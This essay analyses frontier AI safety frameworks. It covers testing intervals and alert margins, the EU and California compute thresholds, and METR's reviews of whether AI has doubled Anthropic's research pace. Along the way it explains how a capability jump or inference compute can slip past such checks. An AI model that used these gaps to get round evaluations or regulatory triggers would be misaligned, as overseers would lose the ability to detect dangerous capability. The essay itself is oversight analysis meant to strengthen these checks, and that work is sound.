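In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2, from February 2025, dropped both figures. The company now runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It also intends to test any model that shows an exceptional increase in capability.

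An alert threshold still depends on a forecast of how much a model could improve before the next round of testing. Such a threshold can work well when progress is gradual. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, and Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards in response. The company judged that a later version could reach the dangerous level within months.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Of the three early policies, only this one made a breakthrough a trigger for testing, but staff had to decide whether one had occurred. More recently, OpenAI has relied on precautionary ratings, including those for ChatGPT agent in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

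A developer gives a model a precautionary rating when it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, even if it hasn't confirmed that the model has. This doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will cross the threshold. However, some models get safeguards they don't need, which restricts legitimate biologists and security researchers. The rating also helps only after the developer has built and tested the new model.

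### A year of progress between two tests

Suppose a developer tests every six months and sets its alert level six months of ordinary progress below the danger threshold. If progress is steady, a model that just avoids the alert will reach the threshold no earlier than the next test. But if a new training method adds a year of progress at once, twice the margin, the model could exceed the threshold immediately and go undetected for almost six months.

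Let T be the time between tests in months, g the pace of progress compared with the past, J the size of the jump and M the margin, with J and M measured in months of ordinary progress. To catch every crossing despite one jump, the developer needs

M ≥ gT + J

If a new training method produces a jump equal to 12 months of usual progress, and progress otherwise continues at the usual pace, testing every six months requires an 18-month margin. Testing every three months reduces the margin to 15 months, and monthly testing reduces it to 13. Even continuous testing would require 12 months, because no test can reveal a method that the developer hasn't yet used.

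The table also accounts for the chance that such a jump occurs. Its assumptions are that jumps happen at random, once every four years on average, that the model starts just under two years of progress below the threshold, and that safeguards begin as soon as a test triggers the alert.

| Time between tests | Margin | Rounds of tests a year | Chance of crossing the threshold before an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
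| 6 months | 6 months | 2 | 20% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 | 15% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 12 | 12% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2 | 11% |
| 3 months | 15 months | 4 | Under 1% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 2 | Under 1% |

Doubling the margin from six months to 12 reduces the risk slightly more than testing six times as often. But if no jump comes, the developer has to restrict its model for the full 12 months before the crossing, or for 18 months with an 18-month margin. Some developers may not accept that while competitors release similar models freely.

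Frequent testing also has drawbacks. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months, it said the change would help it avoid rushed elicitation, and it admitted that it had once finished a set of tests three days late under the older schedule. Thorough outside reviews take even longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's recent investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of work for one person. Four such reviews a year would occupy more than two people permanently, and monthly reviews would overlap.

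Shorter testing intervals help more against a change in pace than against a sudden jump. If the pace of progress doubles (g = 2), six months between tests contain a year of ordinary progress, and the margin needed without any jump rises from six months to 12. Testing every three months brings the margin back to six months. A developer therefore needs a wider margin for jumps and more frequent tests for faster growth. To limit the extra work, the developer can run a short set of automatic tests often and reserve the full set for surprising results or new training methods.

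### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI models face extra requirements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to assess and reduce severe dangers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

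| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by the original developer | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Changes by another company | That company takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | The law covers that company only if it uses or plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself |
| Inference compute for users' answers | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
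| Adjusting the threshold | The European Commission can change it, or designate a model below it | The legislature can change it, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |

The one-third rule comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Act, compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the total, so some inference compute is included, but only when its output helps train the model.

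Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a stage that uses little compute hardly changes the total. DeepSeek's R1, the published recipe for the largest recent change in training methods, fell below every threshold in the table. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reasoning stage added an estimated 6 × 10²³, for a total of 3.9 × 10²⁴, which is 39% of the EU threshold and 4% of California's. If another company had given the same reasoning training to DeepSeek's base model, it would have used about 18% of the original compute, too little to take on a provider's duties in the EU.

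Compute limits miss inference compute for a more basic reason. Developers use training compute once, before release, and can add it up. Users use inference compute afterwards, in amounts the developer may not control and, with an open model, can't see. On the science test in MIRI's analysis, a model just under the EU threshold could match one trained with almost ten times the permitted compute if its user paid for about 14 times as many tokens.

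There are still good reasons to keep compute thresholds. A developer knows its compute budget before it has a model to test, so regulators can hear about a large model early. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also harder to understate than a test score, which depends on the scaffold, the number of attempts and the evaluator's effort. And most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first at companies that train very large models. Once such a company is covered, it keeps its duties even if it changes its training method.

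These arguments support using compute as a first filter but not as a measure of danger. The thresholds fail mainly for small developers and for companies that improve someone else's model. The EU can partly correct this by designating models below 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Commission would first have to notice them. Raising the threshold as training budgets grow would widen this gap, because better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute.

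The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, relies on more than a compute count. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which can include changes in inference compute. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached, and to explain their assumptions. They may give a probability distribution instead of a single date, which lets them account for the chance of a new training method.

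### Monitors for a break in the trend

Developers' thresholds also include changes in the pace of progress. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level of self-improvement is that, for several months, advances like the one from o1 to o3 take a fifth as long as they did in 2024. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, AI research reaches the first level when using AI substantially accelerates progress over historical rates. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, so that its models' contribution compresses two years of progress into one.

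Anthropic's test counts only faster progress that is "attributable to AI." It would not count a doubling in the pace of progress caused by a method that human researchers invented, even though models would reach a cyber or biology threshold just as early. When Claude Mythos Preview rose above the company's earlier trend in spring 2026, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. A monitor for changes in training methods would have to respond to any break in the trend first and look for its cause afterwards.

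In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and criticised its evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the models. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The report's main argument dealt with full automation and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

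METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Outsiders could not easily check the original case because it relied on unpublished tests and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

By summer, there was growing evidence of a large effect. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful for code written by AI. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Doubling researchers' output also doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress,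 because experiments still need time and compute.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

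### What METR found in November

METR published its longer investigation on the same day in November as that review. The 1.9-fold acceleration it found was a rise from about 15 to about 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI data. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis.

The share due to AI decides whether this meets Anthropic's test. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, as METR guessed, then AI alone raised the pace to

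1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level, short of a doubling. At the same share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one. Since METR would not be surprised by a total as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and a company could reasonably report either answer.

Rodriguez describes a different objection, which the philosopher Toby Ord raised in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have caused a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, growth is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On Globaia's figures, that would be 21 points a year instead of 29, and the other 8 points would be a jump equal to about six months of progress at the older rate. A separate calculation that includes other developers' models also gives 1.4. Anthropic may have been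 catching up with its rivals, but METR also suggests that the rivals' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

Ord's reading matters for testing schedules because a jump calls for a wider margin, while a lasting acceleration calls for shorter intervals between tests. The public scores aren't enough to tell the two apart with confidence. Rodriguez notes that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, and that this evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

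Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The details that would best help outsiders recognise a new training method would also help competitors copy it. One solution is to give the full evidence to several independent evaluators, who could publicly disagree about the conclusion.

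Employees' own estimates are a poor substitute for measuring progress. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Despite the 12-fold estimate, measured progress had only about doubled. Such estimates may show that something is changing, but not whether progress has passed a numerical threshold.

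Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold. The company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, so more than a year passed before the public had an independent estimate of it. On METR's central estimate, a developer that tested every six months during that year would have made about a year of ordinary progress between tests.
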